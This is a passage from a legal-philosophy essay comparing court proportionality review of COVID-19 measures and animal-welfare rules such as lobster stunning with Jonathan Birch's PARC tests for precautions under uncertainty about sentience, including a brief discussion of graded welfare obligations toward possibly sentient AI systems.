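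EU law gives legislatures discretion even where they have technical advice. The Netherlands lost a challenge to an EU ban on fishing with electric pulse trawls. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-733/19* (2021) that the legislature need not base such a choice on scientific and technical opinions alone.

The main objection to courts deferring to parliament on sentience is that lobsters cannot vote. Courts trust parliaments with moral disputes partly because the people who lose had a chance to take part and can try again. A restaurant owner who objects to Rule A can vote against the government at the next election if parliament adopts it, but lobsters have no such recourse if parliament rejects it.

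In *Animal Rights*, a collection edited by Herlin-Karnell and Arvidsson (2025), the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl argues that the "we" that makes EU law is a group of humans, and that animals enter that law mainly as objects that people use. In the Belgian case, the Strasbourg judges spoke of restraint towards a "choice of society", but on Lindahl's account the animals are not part of the society that chooses. He does not conclude that judges should take over these decisions, and he warns that adding animal rights to the EU's Charter could be largely symbolic unless Europe also changes the law of property, companies and consumption.

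The objection applies only when parliament declines to protect the animals. If parliament adopts Rule A and a fishmonger complains, the fishmonger bears the burden but can vote, so the usual reason for deference holds. The Belgian believers could vote too, but a small minority can be outvoted every time, and no member of either parliament voted against the decrees.

Defenders of deference can reply that lobsters have human allies. The animal-welfare association GAIA took part in the Belgian consultations and later in the Strasbourg proceedings, and many voters dislike the boiling of live crustaceans. But those voters may care more about taxes or hospitals, and nothing ensures that their sympathy matches what the animals suffer.

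Lobsters cannot vote, which weakens parliament's claim to have the last word on how they are treated. But judges do not represent lobsters either, and the lack of a vote gives judges no extra knowledge of the lobster nervous system. It is therefore a stronger reason for courts to examine how parliament reached its decision than to replace that decision with their own.

The European Court of Human Rights already defers more to legislatures that have done their work carefully. Judges could apply the same approach here by asking whether parliament obtained the available evidence, heard from anyone who spoke for the animals, and explained why it thought the evidence too weak. A parliament that had commissioned a review of three hundred studies and answered its findings would deserve much more deference than one that had left crustaceans out because nobody raised the subject. This would go beyond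 the German climate ruling, in which the court found that parliament had no separate duty to investigate or give reasons.

Such a review has obvious limits, because Parliament could commission an excellent report and then do nothing. Judge Kūris has objected more generally to the Strasbourg court reviewing only the process.

Such a review also needs someone entitled to ask for it. One state can bring a complaint against another in Strasbourg, but people and organisations can complain only if they claim to be victims of a violation themselves. In the Belgian case, the court turned away two applicants because they lived in Brussels, where the decrees did not apply. An animal-protection group that complained about the lack of a stunning rule for lobsters would have an even weaker claim to be a victim.

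## What courts did with uncertain facts in the COVID-19 pandemic

Courts that leave decisions to parliament still need a way to check decisions that rest on poor evidence. The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest recent test of how they do this. Governments closed schools, churches and borders before anyone knew how much each closure would help, and people challenged the closures in court while scientists still disagreed about them.

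### The German emergency brake

In April 2021 infections in Germany were rising exponentially, a more contagious variant was spreading, and only 6.9% of the population had received two vaccine doses. The states had agreed on common measures but applied them differently. The federal parliament therefore passed a law known as the emergency brake, which took effect on 23 April and was set to expire by 30 June. Its restrictions applied automatically in any city or district where infections stayed above a threshold for three days in a row.

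| New infections per 100,000 people in seven days | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | A household could meet only one person from outside it, plus that person's children under 14. Nobody could be out between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. without a recognised reason. Pupils alternated between the classroom and home. |
| More than 165 | Schools could not teach in classrooms at all. |

The curfew had exceptions for work, emergencies, urgent care of other people, tending animals and, until midnight, exercising alone.

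In May 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew but left open whether it was constitutional (press release, *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law*, 2021). It gave its main rulings on 19 November even though the law had expired, because similar measures might return. The judges unanimously upheld the contact limits and the curfew (*Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)*, 2021) and the school closures (*Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)*, 2021).

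### How sure parliament had to be

The judges began with the rule that when a restriction seriously interferes with people's rights, doubts about the facts may not simply count against those people. This resembles Alexy's epistemic law of balancing, but the judges added an exception. If the restriction protects important constitutional interests, and scientists can't yet give parliament firm answers, the court asks only whether parliament's assessment was tenable on the information it had at the time. Both conditions held in April 2021, since lives were at stake and the virus was new.

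To be tenable, an assessment still needs a sufficiently reliable basis. Parliament had heard experts in committee and relied on the Robert Koch Institute, the national public-health agency, which rated the risk to the population as very high. On 22 April, 5,049 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. Experts disagreed about how the pandemic would develop, but nobody had produced reliable findings that the danger was small.

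The curfew's effect was much less certain. Experts agreed that people mostly caught the virus indoors and that fewer meetings meant fewer infections, but they had not settled what a night curfew added and could not fully separate its effect from those of other measures. Parliament reasoned that people relax in the evening and ignore the rules in private homes, and that officials can monitor a curfew fairly easily. The judges found this reasoning tenable. Checking private gatherings instead would have meant sending officials into people's homes, which is hardly milder. The judges added that only extreme danger could justify an extensive curfew.

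The court did not use Alexy's weight formula, and the curfew would not obviously pass it. If both sides have equal abstract weight, the curfew scores 2 and fails, as does Rule B, the ban on selling crabs and lobsters. If protecting life has twice the abstract weight of the freedoms on the other side, the result is 4 / (4 × 2 × 1/2) = 1, a tie, and the curfew passes. A parliament defending Rule B could hardly claim that animal protection weighs twice as much as a fisherman's freedom to work. It could still argue that animal protection is an important constitutional interest and ask for the same lenient review, but the court has so far explained that leniency by the danger to human life.

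### Closed schools

The school case was harder for the government, because children rarely became seriously ill and so gained little themselves from the closures. The court sent medical, educational and statistical bodies a long list of questions, including how much schools contributed to infections and how the closures had affected pupils. Where data were missing, it asked whether the virus was too unpredictable or whether someone could have collected the data.

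The experts disagreed about infection. Some thought schools had not driven the pandemic, while virologists at the Charité, a Berlin hospital, thought children spread the virus at least as much as adults because they have more contacts. A group of statisticians in Munich held that open schools with regular testing would curb infections better than closed ones, but no other expert shared that view.

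This disagreement determined the outcome of the necessity stage. Testing pupils twice a week would have burdened them less than closing their schools, but testing also had to be clearly as effective as closure, and one group's opinion did not establish that.

The evidence that school closures harmed pupils was firmer. According to the head of the German Teachers' Association, each pupil had lost between 350 and 800 hours of classroom teaching since March 2020, about half a school year on average. The children who suffered most were those from disadvantaged families and those in primary school, who need a teacher in the room to learn to read and write. The judges counted all the closures together, including earlier ones ordered by the states, because each closure widened the gaps left by the last.

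The closures survived the balancing stage partly because parliament had limited them. Schools closed completely only at 165 weekly infections per 100,000 people, although many other places had to close at 100. The states could exempt final-year classes and special-needs schools and offer emergency childcare, and they had to provide distance learning wherever possible. The court recognised a constitutional right to school education for the first time, and held that pupils could use it to demand distance learning if their school offered hardly any. *The recognition of a “right to school education” in Germany* reports that critics doubt the new right gives children much concrete benefit.

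The judges called the expiry date essential. In their view, an end date is usually a far better safeguard than parliament's ordinary duty to monitor a law's results, because the restriction lapses unless parliament re-examines the facts and votes to renew it. They expected that school closures would no longer be justified once the state had offered every eligible person a vaccine.

### Review that becomes stricter with time

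Under both orders, the longer a serious restriction is in force, the more conclusive the findings behind it must be, provided that the state could have obtained better ones. Suppose the government keeps schools closed because it is unclear whether testing would be enough, and this is unclear because parliament never authorised anyone to collect the data. The pupils' interests then gain weight in the balance. The objection that testing costs too much also loses weight the longer the state puts off finding out whether testing works.

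The judges set two limits on this. If researchers cannot improve the data, the state may keep acting on what it has. The state also must not leave people in great danger merely because it neglected research that might have revealed a less restrictive way to protect them.

The court also said that future school closures would be harder to justify if the state had not made sensible preparations, such as better ventilation, larger rooms and digital teaching. It called these preparations "precautions", although their purpose was to protect pupils from the next restriction rather than from the virus. For the restrictions themselves, the court relied on the state's duty to protect life and health, which can include precautionary measures, rather than on a separate precautionary principle.

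The court thought the state had done enough research for the time being. The law on infections required an outside evaluation of the measures, and the health ministry was helping to pay for a study that covered schools. The judges acknowledged that useful data from schools were missing although the danger had lasted more than a year. But the law under review applied for only about two months, too short for new research to affect it.

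This is the least convincing part of the ruling. The judges counted the harm to pupils over the whole pandemic, but they largely excused the missing research because one law was in force only briefly. Pupils had been losing lessons for a year, which is long enough to learn something about testing in schools. The federal parliament could answer that the states run the schools, but the harm to a child who can't read is the same whichever level of government failed to collect the data.

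### England, Canada and Scotland

English judges examined the evidence much less closely. The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the first national lockdown, which ministers had imposed by regulations in March 2020. In *Dolan* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that public-health legislation gave ministers the power to impose it, and refused him permission to pursue his human-rights arguments. The judges regarded the balance between health and other interests as a political judgement for a government answerable to Parliament. As in Germany, the government's case was helped by the rules being temporary. The High Court had counted in its favour that ministers had to review the restrictions at least every 21 days and end any that were no longer necessary.

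Canada's leading case took almost six years. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2026), Newfoundland and Labrador barred non-residents early in the pandemic unless they had exceptional circumstances and advance approval. Kimberley Taylor of Nova Scotia asked to enter for her mother's burial. CFJC Today's *Newfoundland’s COVID-19 travel restriction a justifiable Charter infringement* (2026) reports that officials refused her on 8 May 2020 and approved a second request eight days later.

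The province had repealed the ban by the time of the appeal, but the Supreme Court of Canada decided the case anyway, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). It was the court's first constitutional challenge to a COVID-19 emergency measure, according to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). On 13 February 2026, the court held that the ban had limited Taylor's constitutional right to move within the country, and that the limit was justified (Supreme Court of Canada, 2026). The five-judge majority found that the benefits to public health outweighed temporary limits on movement, according to Mach's *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights* (2026). Of the other four judges, three would have allowed her appeal in part for different reasons, and one would have dismissed it.

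In January 2021, Scottish ministers closed places of worship across most of Scotland, except for weddings and funerals, and 27 church leaders challenged the closure. In *Philip v Scottish Ministers* (2021), Lord Braid, a judge of the Court of Session, found it disproportionate, though he did not hold that churches had to open without restrictions. He accepted that the threat was serious and that ministers deserved some latitude. But he found that they had not shown why admitting limited numbers under safety rules would be too dangerous, and that they had given too little weight to the importance of worshipping together.

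In both the Scottish and the German case, nobody had properly tested the milder measure. Lord Braid expected the Scottish ministers to show that it was not enough, whereas the German judges required clear evidence from the pupils that it was. A lobster boat owner who offered stunning as an alternative to Rule B would therefore much prefer Lord Braid's approach.

### Birch on closed borders and closed schools

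In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Birch (2024) tries out his PARC tests on pandemic border closures and school closures. He asks how a panel of randomly chosen citizens might have judged them. He offers some opinions of his own but leaves the verdict to the imagined panel.

In March 2020 Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders to foreigners and made returning citizens quarantine, usually in hotels. Britain's scientific advisers had called a complete closure "draconian". Birch thinks such closures are permissible in principle, because neither the right to travel nor the right to return to one's own country is absolute. Closures might only postpone an epidemic, but they could be part of an adequate package if the government used the time to expand hospitals and testing.

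Birch has more doubts about whether the measures went too far. Australia capped arrivals to match the capacity of its quarantine hotels, which kept some citizens out of their own country. A panel might have let some of them quarantine at home, depending on how much it trusted them to stay there. The last test, consistency, includes checking whether a precaution creates a serious new threat. Here Birch mentions food shortages in countries that depend on imports.

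Newfoundland's ban also raises the question of whether it was excessive. Its exemptions made it milder than a complete closure, but eight days is a long time to wait for an exemption to attend a burial.

Birch and the German court agree on much about schools, and neither expects closures alone to control an epidemic. British modellers estimated in March 2020 that closing schools would cut the virus's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, by 10% to 20%. They could not say how likely this was to bring the number below 1, which would make the epidemic shrink. Birch accepts closures on this evidence as part of a package of measures, but he prefers partial closures where they would be enough.

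He also agrees that repeated closures change the answer. He thinks a panel would plausibly have accepted one long closure in 2020 and another in early 2021. He thinks it would have been less likely to accept closing schools for two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, the strategy in a paper from Imperial College London.

But the court and Birch treat the children's losses differently. The court regarded a closure as a restriction of the pupils' right, so it weighed their losses against the closure when balancing. Birch considers those losses mainly under consistency. He cites Sarah Lewis and colleagues, who argued that the precautionary principle required schools to stay open because closing them risked catastrophic harm to children. An appeal to precaution could therefore support either policy. Birch would look for a measure that is proportionate to both risks and, if there is none,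 decide which risk is worse. Germany tried such a compromise with alternating classes until infections passed 165.

The court also asked what the state had done to learn more and prepare for the next wave. None of Birch's four questions covers this directly, so a panel could approve a third closure without asking why nobody had studied the first two. Birch's main complaint about the pandemic, however, is that, as far as he knows, no country gave the public a say in whether closing schools was proportionate. German pupils and parents had a say only after parliament had closed the schools, and mostly through experts and lawyers.

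### Whether the courts were too lenient

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation that brought one of the complaints about the curfew, objects that the court stressed parliament's discretion at almost every step. It accepts that the judges were meticulous, but says they asked only whether parliament's choices were justifiable, and many choices seem justifiable in a pandemic.

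The legal scholar Lee Marsons gave an early reply in *Covid-19 and the health protection regulations*, a piece on the English lockdown written in April 2020, before *Dolan*. Marsons argues that judges have no expertise in medical forecasts, on which even doctors disagreed. Because a mistake could kill many people, voters should, in Marsons's view, be able to remove whoever is responsible. A new disease might also justify "an immediate precautionary approach" that looks excessive in hindsight. Marsons would let courts correct particular harms, for example by requiring help for victims of domestic violence, without striking down the whole lockdown.

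This is persuasive for the first weeks of a pandemic, but Marsons also relies on the government's access to the best medical advice, and that advice was less settled than it looked. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) describes how Britain's scientific advisers favoured limited measures in early March 2020 because they feared that suppressing the virus too aggressively would bring a disastrous second wave in the autumn. By the middle of the month they had turned to aggressive suppression. One model they discussed on 16 March projected that, in a bad case, the milder strategy would still leave hospitals needing at least eight times as many critical-care beds as they had.

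A court that followed the experts would have upheld two opposing strategies within a fortnight. Birch thinks the advisers' major mistake was to rely too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions. The case for the milder strategy depended on several assumptions, including that no vaccine would arrive soon enough. Judges can ask which assumptions a forecast depends on and whether anyone is checking them, even though they can't build a better model of an epidemic themselves.

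The German court's rule about time lets judges be lenient at first and stricter later, but so far they have mostly been lenient. The judges said they did not need to decide whether a longer pandemic would have called for stricter standards of evidence, because the emergency brake had expired. According to a European Court of Human Rights document on Lexploria, some applicants have since challenged the German school closures at that court, complaining of damage to their development, mental health and future careers.

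### Temporary rules for lobsters

A legislature could use the same method for Rule A, the stunning requirement. The rule might lapse after five years unless renewed, and a ministry would have to fund studies of stunned lobsters in the meantime. If those studies showed that the stunner only paralyses the animals, the legislature could require a quick mechanical kill instead. If the ministry had funded no studies, a fishmonger who had bought a stunner could fairly ask why he should keep bearing the cost of the rule when the government had not tried to resolve the uncertainty behind it.

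An expiry date would help less with Rule B, because a fisherman who has sold his boat does not get it back when the ban lapses. The animals could also lose their protection just because the legislature was too busy to renew the ban.

Over time, courts should accept less guesswork about how well stunners work, but they should continue to tolerate doubt about sentience that research cannot remove. Under the German approach, a court would not strike down a rule merely because that doubt remained, if the government had paid for serious research.

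In the pandemic, useful data arrived within weeks. The Robert Koch Institute published infection figures every day, and once infections fell, the emergency brake stopped applying without further debate. By 11 June 2021, almost three weeks before the law expired, its contact limits no longer applied anywhere in Germany. No one can measure lobster suffering this way, so a legislature would have to choose a renewal date for Rule A without knowing whether there would be new evidence to consider by then.

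## Birch's four tests compared with the legal test

Birch uses three framework principles, not the PARC tests, to argue that people should take precautions for a being that may feel nothing. He tried out the PARC tests on pandemic border and school closures.

### The three framework principles

Slightly shortened, the principles in *The Edge of Sentience* are:

1. People ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity is indefensible or if the precautions are less than proportionate.
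2. If a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. People will reasonably disagree about the answer, but they ought to reach a decision instead of leaving the matter open indefinitely.
3. People should judge proportionality through informed, democratic and inclusive processes, and should revisit their decisions periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges.

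In the 1990s the theologian Michael Banner, who chaired the UK's Animals in Science Committee, proposed principles that sounded stricter: people should never inflict certain harms on animals, must justify any other harm by a good that outweighs it, and must keep even justified harm as small as reasonably possible. Birch objects to "reasonably possible" because it is always possible to stop an activity. People could give up driving to spare the animals that cars hit, but few would accept a duty to do so. He therefore asks for "proportionate" steps, which do enough to reduce the risk of suffering. How much is enough depends on the reasons for the activity and on the evidence about how severe and prolonged the suffering may be.

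The second principle applies whatever a person privately believes. A cook who boils a live crab without looking into the evidence is negligent, and one who knows the evidence but refuses to take proportionate steps is reckless. But the principle doesn't guarantee the animal any protection. Birch imagines scientists finding enough evidence to make dust mites sentience candidates. People would then have to consider precautions, but might conclude that none would be proportionate. The German climate ruling likewise obliges parliament to heed warnings but leaves it free to choose its response.

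Birch keeps the principles thin so that people with very different ethical and religious views can accept them. The legal scholar John Adenitire, among others, has criticised this strategy.

### The four tests

A citizens' panel applies the PARC tests in order to a shortlist of options. An option that fails a test drops out, and one that passes all four counts as proportionate. Birch's definitions, lightly reworded, are:

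1. Permissibility in principle: the response is compatible with our shared values, so it could form part of a proportionate response if it also meets the other conditions.
2. Adequacy: the response reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no response can do that, it must deliver the best risk reduction that any option permissible in principle can achieve.
3. Reasonable necessity: the response imposes no harms or costs beyond those reasonably necessary to achieve adequacy, and minimises the ones it does impose. Suspending someone's rights counts as a harm or cost.
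4. Consistency: people can reconcile the response with their attitude towards other risks, including any new risks that the response creates. Sometimes they can do this by justifying a departure from past practice.

The first test has a legal part and a moral part. International human-rights law treats some rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, as absolute. Others are qualified, meaning a public authority may restrict them as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Under Birch's test, a precaution that violates an absolute right fails immediately, while one that restricts a qualified right goes on to the later tests. A panel may also reject a lawful option because it departs too far from shared moral values. Birch's example is a coercive programme of mandatory vaccination.

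Birch's list of absolute rights needs a correction because it includes freedom of religion. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may not suspend this freedom even in an emergency, but they may limit how people practise their religion. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows such limits. Read literally, Birch's list would require the panel to reject compulsory stunning in religious slaughter, which both European courts upheld, before discussing the animals.

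Birch's adequacy test is more demanding than the German prohibition of insufficient protection, which a state breaches only if it falls well short of the goal. The panel must reject anything that leaves an unacceptable risk, unless no better option exists.

Birch illustrates reasonable necessity with the EU's 2018 ban on three neonicotinoid insecticides, which went further than the 2013 restrictions. Policymakers could have banned all neonicotinoids, or all synthetic pesticides, but thought this excessive for the specific threat to bees. Birch takes no position on whether they were right. He wants a panel to debate such questions, because policymakers are often tempted to add extra measures to a package that is already adequate.

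To test for consistency, a panel should check that the measures it is considering don't work against each other. Britain's did in the summer of 2020, when the government encouraged people to eat in restaurants while it prepared for a second wave of COVID-19. In animal policy, the panel should also compare the protection given to different groups of animals. If crabs get less protection than vertebrates, the evidence has to justify the difference.

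### What Birch borrowed and what only looks similar

Birch presents his four tests as a "pragmatic analysis", a proposal about which questions to discuss and in what order. The chapter that sets them out doesn't mention the German four-stage review. He takes the distinction between absolute and qualified rights from human-rights law. For the consistency test, he cites the European Commission, which expects precautions to match earlier measures in similar areas. Birch thinks a strict duty to follow precedent would make policy too conservative when evidence changes quickly, so his test allows departures from precedent if people can justify them.

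The other main source of Birch's framework is the philosopher Daniel Steel. In *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), a reply to commentaries on his earlier paper, Birch said he was aiming for proportionality in Steel's sense, which has two parts. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the principle used to justify it doesn't also prohibit it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces the threat effectively with as few side effects as possible. The 2024 tests of adequacy and reasonable necessity cover much the same ground as efficiency, so they may well have developed from Steel's idea without influence from German law. An indirect legal influence is possible, since human-rights courts also ask about necessity, but Birch doesn't claim one.

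| Legal idea | Nearest PARC test | Main difference | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | None | The framework principles supply the aim before the panel meets | Parallel |
| Absolute and qualified rights | Permissibility in principle | A panel can also reject a lawful option on moral grounds | Borrowed from human-rights law |
| Suitability | Adequacy | A measure must do enough, not merely help | Parallel |
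| Duty to protect enough | Adequacy | If no option is good enough, the panel must choose the most protective one | Parallel |
| Necessity | Reasonable necessity | A milder option needs to be adequate, not equally effective | Parallel |
| The Commission's consistency criterion | Consistency | Justified breaks with precedent are allowed, and new risks count | Adapted from the Commission and Steel |
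| Balancing | None | The panel weighs gains and losses mainly when it decides what risk is acceptable | No direct counterpart |

Rule B, the ban on selling crabs and lobsters, could pass the necessity test in a German court. Under Birch's version of necessity, the ban fails if a milder option is good enough, even if that option protects somewhat fewer animals. Birch's version is closer to the British one.

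### The missing balancing stage

Birch accepts that people have to ask, informally, whether a precaution would do more harm than the problem it addresses. He leaves out a formal comparison of gains and losses because he thinks there is often no common unit for measuring them. One of his examples is a proposed moratorium on AI research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. The moratorium might prevent terrible suffering in a new kind of being, but it might also mean forgoing enormous economic gains. Birch asks a panel to decide how much risk is acceptable and then look for a reasonable way to reduce the risk to that level, rather than weigh the suffering against the economic gains.

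Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 100 crabs that cooks now boil alive, 90 would still face a death that may be painful if chefs were only given a leaflet. Under Rule A, the stunning requirement, 30 would still face such a death, and adding a quick mechanical kill would reduce that to 3. Under Rule B, the ban, none would. If the panel regards 40 as acceptable, Rule A is adequate and the ban goes beyond what is necessary. If it accepts only 5, Rule A is adequate only with the mechanical kill, and the ban still goes beyond what is necessary. If it accepts only 1, the ban is the only adequate option, so it passes the test of reasonable necessity.

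The ban would then protect 3 more crabs in every 100 than the mechanical kill, but it would close the whole trade. A German court would ask at the balancing stage whether such a small advantage justified such a large loss. None of Birch's tests directly requires this comparison, so a measure that causes a large loss for a small benefit could pass.

The problem is worse when no option reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Suppose illegal sales would leave 2 crabs in 100 exposed even under the ban, and the panel still accepts only 1. The adequacy test then requires the best risk reduction available, which is the ban, although it now protects only one more crab in 100 than the mechanical kill. Cost isn't part of the definition of adequacy, and reasonable necessity rules out only costs that aren't needed to achieve adequacy.

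Birch could answer that a sensible panel would never get this far. Experts tell the panel about the likely harms and costs at the first test, so the panel can consider them when deciding what risk is acceptable. At the third test, the panel asks whether it can justify the harms to the people affected, and it would have trouble telling a boat owner that he must lose his living for one crab in a hundred. At the fourth, it compares the ban with the much milder law on pigs.

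These safeguards make an extreme result unlikely, but they depend on how the panel understands "acceptable" and "reasonably". A panel that considers only the crabs when it sets the acceptable risk can follow the definitions correctly and still end up with the ban. In legal balancing, judges have to say why the gain justifies the loss, and the boat owner can challenge their answer. In the PARC tests, the panel may do the equivalent reasoning without stating it when it chooses the level of risk.

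Moving the weighing into acceptability can also leave animals with too little protection. People who accept the risk of driving mostly bear it themselves. The panel members who decide what risk is acceptable for lobsters bear only the burdens of the precautions, so they have a reason to tolerate too much risk. Birch recognises that judging a risk to others is a moral matter and not just one of self-interest. He still wants the public to decide, because he doesn't think ethicists have special knowledge of how much each value should count.

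Birch's proposal to ban octopus farming shows how a ban can pass his tests without a separate balancing stage. He thinks it very unlikely that octopus farms could meet reasonable expectations about welfare and humane slaughter. If he is right, no rule about tanks or killing methods would be adequate, and a ban is reasonably necessary. He doesn't need to calculate how much octopus suffering would outweigh a farmer's profit, but he still has to say what people can reasonably expect of a farm. People who disagree about how much octopuses matter would disagree about that too.

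### How the strength of the evidence counts

Birch deliberately sets a low evidential bar for starting a debate about precautions, but he wants the strength of the evidence to influence which measure the panel then chooses. Experts would tell the panel how confident they were on a scale like the IPCC's, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. They would also use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities.

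British officials already have a vocabulary for expressing probabilities, but on their scale a "realistic possibility" starts at 40%. Birch considers this too high. His definition of a sentience candidate uses the same phrase, so an official who applied the British scale to it would exclude any animal thought to have a 30% chance of being sentient.

The PARC tests don't specify how much evidence a severe measure needs, whereas Alexy's epistemic law of balancing requires more certainty as the burden on people grows. Under Birch's procedure, a panel told that confidence in sentience is low could decide that the risk is already close to acceptable and a mild measure is enough, or that the possible suffering is so bad that the low confidence hardly matters.

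#### Thresholds and degrees

Birch's earlier framework set a threshold of one credible indicator of sentience. Some commentators wanted at least two, so that a single flawed experiment could not bring a whole group of animals under the law. Their worry had a basis in research on crabs. Experiments from around 1990 seemed to show that opiates relieve pain in two species, but a later team failed to reproduce the result in another species and suggested that the drug had only made the crabs temporarily unable to move.

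Birch kept the threshold at one indicator but conceded that if an order of animals has only one, a government may fund urgent research first and review the question soon. If the research finds nothing significant, the government should presume in favour of protection. The 2024 book has a similar intermediate category, the investigation priority. Companies that farm animals in this category would need a licence and would have to follow a code of good practice if no welfare rules existed yet. Birch's thresholds therefore already produce some gradation in precautions. For example, a king-prawn farmer might need a licence even though king prawns are not yet sentience candidates.

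Other writers want precautions to vary more continuously. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, Ng (2017) argues for different degrees of precaution, with more caution where the benefits are high compared with the costs. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) considers a principle that multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Carranza Pinedo (2026) also discusses how precaution should relate to doubt in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*. Shriver offers a possible compromise in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, which distinguishes precautionary from probabilistic approaches and recommends the precautionary one for giving animals basic protections.

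The most detailed scheme of this kind concerns AI systems. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, combines thresholds with degrees. Thresholds determine when a developer takes on a new type of obligation, and the weight of the system's welfare rises with the evidence. The obligations connected with a capacity for good and bad experiences come in three steps:

1. At the first threshold, developers avoid needlessly activating signals that may be unpleasant for the system, and document the relevant design choices.
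2. At the second, they monitor the system's welfare, actively minimise unpleasant states and are open with users about this.
3. At the third, they have positive duties towards its welfare and need a strong justification for any use that compromises it.

Mikeda assesses four other dimensions similarly, including self-monitoring and agency. OpenClaw, an AI agent that plans tasks, remembers earlier sessions and writes new skills for itself, scores fairly high on agency, but Mikeda finds only weak evidence of experience. Its developers would therefore have to document its goals, monitor it for unexpected properties and hold an ethical review before putting it to new high-stakes uses, but they would not owe it strong protection. Mikeda calls the thresholds provisional and the methods for combining the dimensions incomplete.

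A schedule like this is easier to follow than Birch's tests, because a developer can look up its obligations for a given level of evidence. Its weakness is that it mostly leaves out how burdensome each obligation is. A similar schedule for lobsters might require quick mechanical killing only where the evidence of sentience is strong, even though the method takes only seconds. Protection should depend on both the strength of the evidence and the burden of the measure, as it does under Alexy's approach.

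Thresholds have a different weakness. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, points out that any estimate of the probability that an AI system is sentient has a wide margin of error. If the estimate is near the threshold, nobody can be confident which side the system is on. This would be a serious problem if crossing the threshold brought full protection. In Birch's framework, crossing it only obliges people to consider precautions, so including a being by mistake mainly wastes time on debate. Leaving one out by mistake is worse, which is a good reason to keep the threshold low.

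McClelland also reads the precautionary principle as requiring only fairly undemanding measures, and objects that a sentient AI might deserve more. That reading doesn't fit Birch's proposals, which include bans. But the objection applies to the weight formula, because a being that turns out to be sentient will have received less than it was owed.

As an alternative, McClelland suggests asking whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Similarly, scientists can rule out colour experiences in sharks without deciding whether sharks are conscious, because sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. McClelland's question could exclude some AI systems from the debate, but it would settle less about crayfish. The stressed crayfish that became bolder on an anti-anxiety drug seem to have a state that would feel bad if they were conscious, but it is unclear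 whether they feel it.

One argument for a clear threshold comes from the political debate over crabs. In 2005 a panel of the European Food Safety Authority said the evidence clearly showed that decapods can experience pain. In 2009 representatives of British bioscience replied that extensive studies had produced no such evidence. Birch thinks the panel overstated the case and its critics misled in the other direction, since few studies existed and the most recent ones pointed to sentience. He wanted a published standard both sides could accept in advance. A scheme with many levels would give interest groups more boundaries to fight over, because each one would change what someone had to pay.

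### Whether law can be precise enough

Colin Klein raised a more general doubt in his commentary on Birch's 2017 paper. Following Steel, he treats the precautionary principle as a meta-norm, a rule about how to make other rules. On Steel's account, it requires legislators not to let scientific uncertainty stop them from acting. Klein expects laws based on such a norm to be less fine-grained than people would like. To fill the gap, he suggests looking at the ethics of studying looted artefacts.

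He also gave an example of how the principle might contradict itself. It seems to forbid research on decapods, because they may be sentient, but also to require it, because the research might help to cure cancer. Birch replied that his framework neither forbids nor requires such research. It brings decapods within the scope of animal-welfare law, and leaves open how that law should regulate research on them.

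The reply deals with the contradiction but is largely a concession on the point about precision. Birch said his framework was meant to start debates about the content of the law, not to settle them. He also defended a deliberately coarse law that protects a whole order of animals on evidence from one species, because waiting for evidence about each species would leave too many animals unprotected.

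The PARC tests are a partial answer to Klein, because a panel can use them to compare specific measures. The panel can accept Rule A and reject Rule B, or require stunning in restaurants but set different conditions for laboratories. Courts can be even more precise when they decide individual cases. The Bremen judges, for example, allowed some steps of the macaque experiments but not others.

However, most of this precision concerns people. A legislature can give a restaurant that sells six lobsters a year more time than a large processor to buy a stunner, because the businesses' accounts show what each can afford. The legislature has no comparable records of how much a lobster, a crayfish or a king prawn feels. Britain avoided this problem by protecting all decapods alike.

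## Objections to weighing, and the rights-based alternative

A court that reaches the balancing stage has to decide which loss matters more. If the question is whether fishmongers must stun lobsters before boiling them, the court can find out the price of a stunner, but nobody knows how much two minutes in boiling water hurts a lobster, or whether it hurts at all. Some legal scholars think no court can honestly make such a comparison, because the two losses have no common measure. Others object that a right is worth little if a judge can outweigh it. Both groups were writing about human rights, where nobody doubts that there is someone to protect.

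### Weighing without a scale

Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), Grégoire Webber, in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), and Francisco Urbina, in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017), all make versions of the objection about measurement. It runs like this:

1. A judge who says that a gain outweighs a loss is saying that there is more of something on one side than on the other.
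2. That claim needs a scale on which both sides have a place.
3. Values such as religious freedom and the welfare of animals have no such scale in common.
4. The judge has therefore measured nothing, and could as well have decided the other way.

The American judge Antonin Scalia compared weighing competing interests to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Tsakyrakis argues that the language of weights lets judges look neutral while they avoid the moral argument. Webber would have legislatures work out what a right includes, instead of leaving courts to weigh it afterwards. Urbina argues that balancing needs a scale that doesn't exist if it is a technique, and gives judges no legal guidance if it is open-ended moral reasoning.

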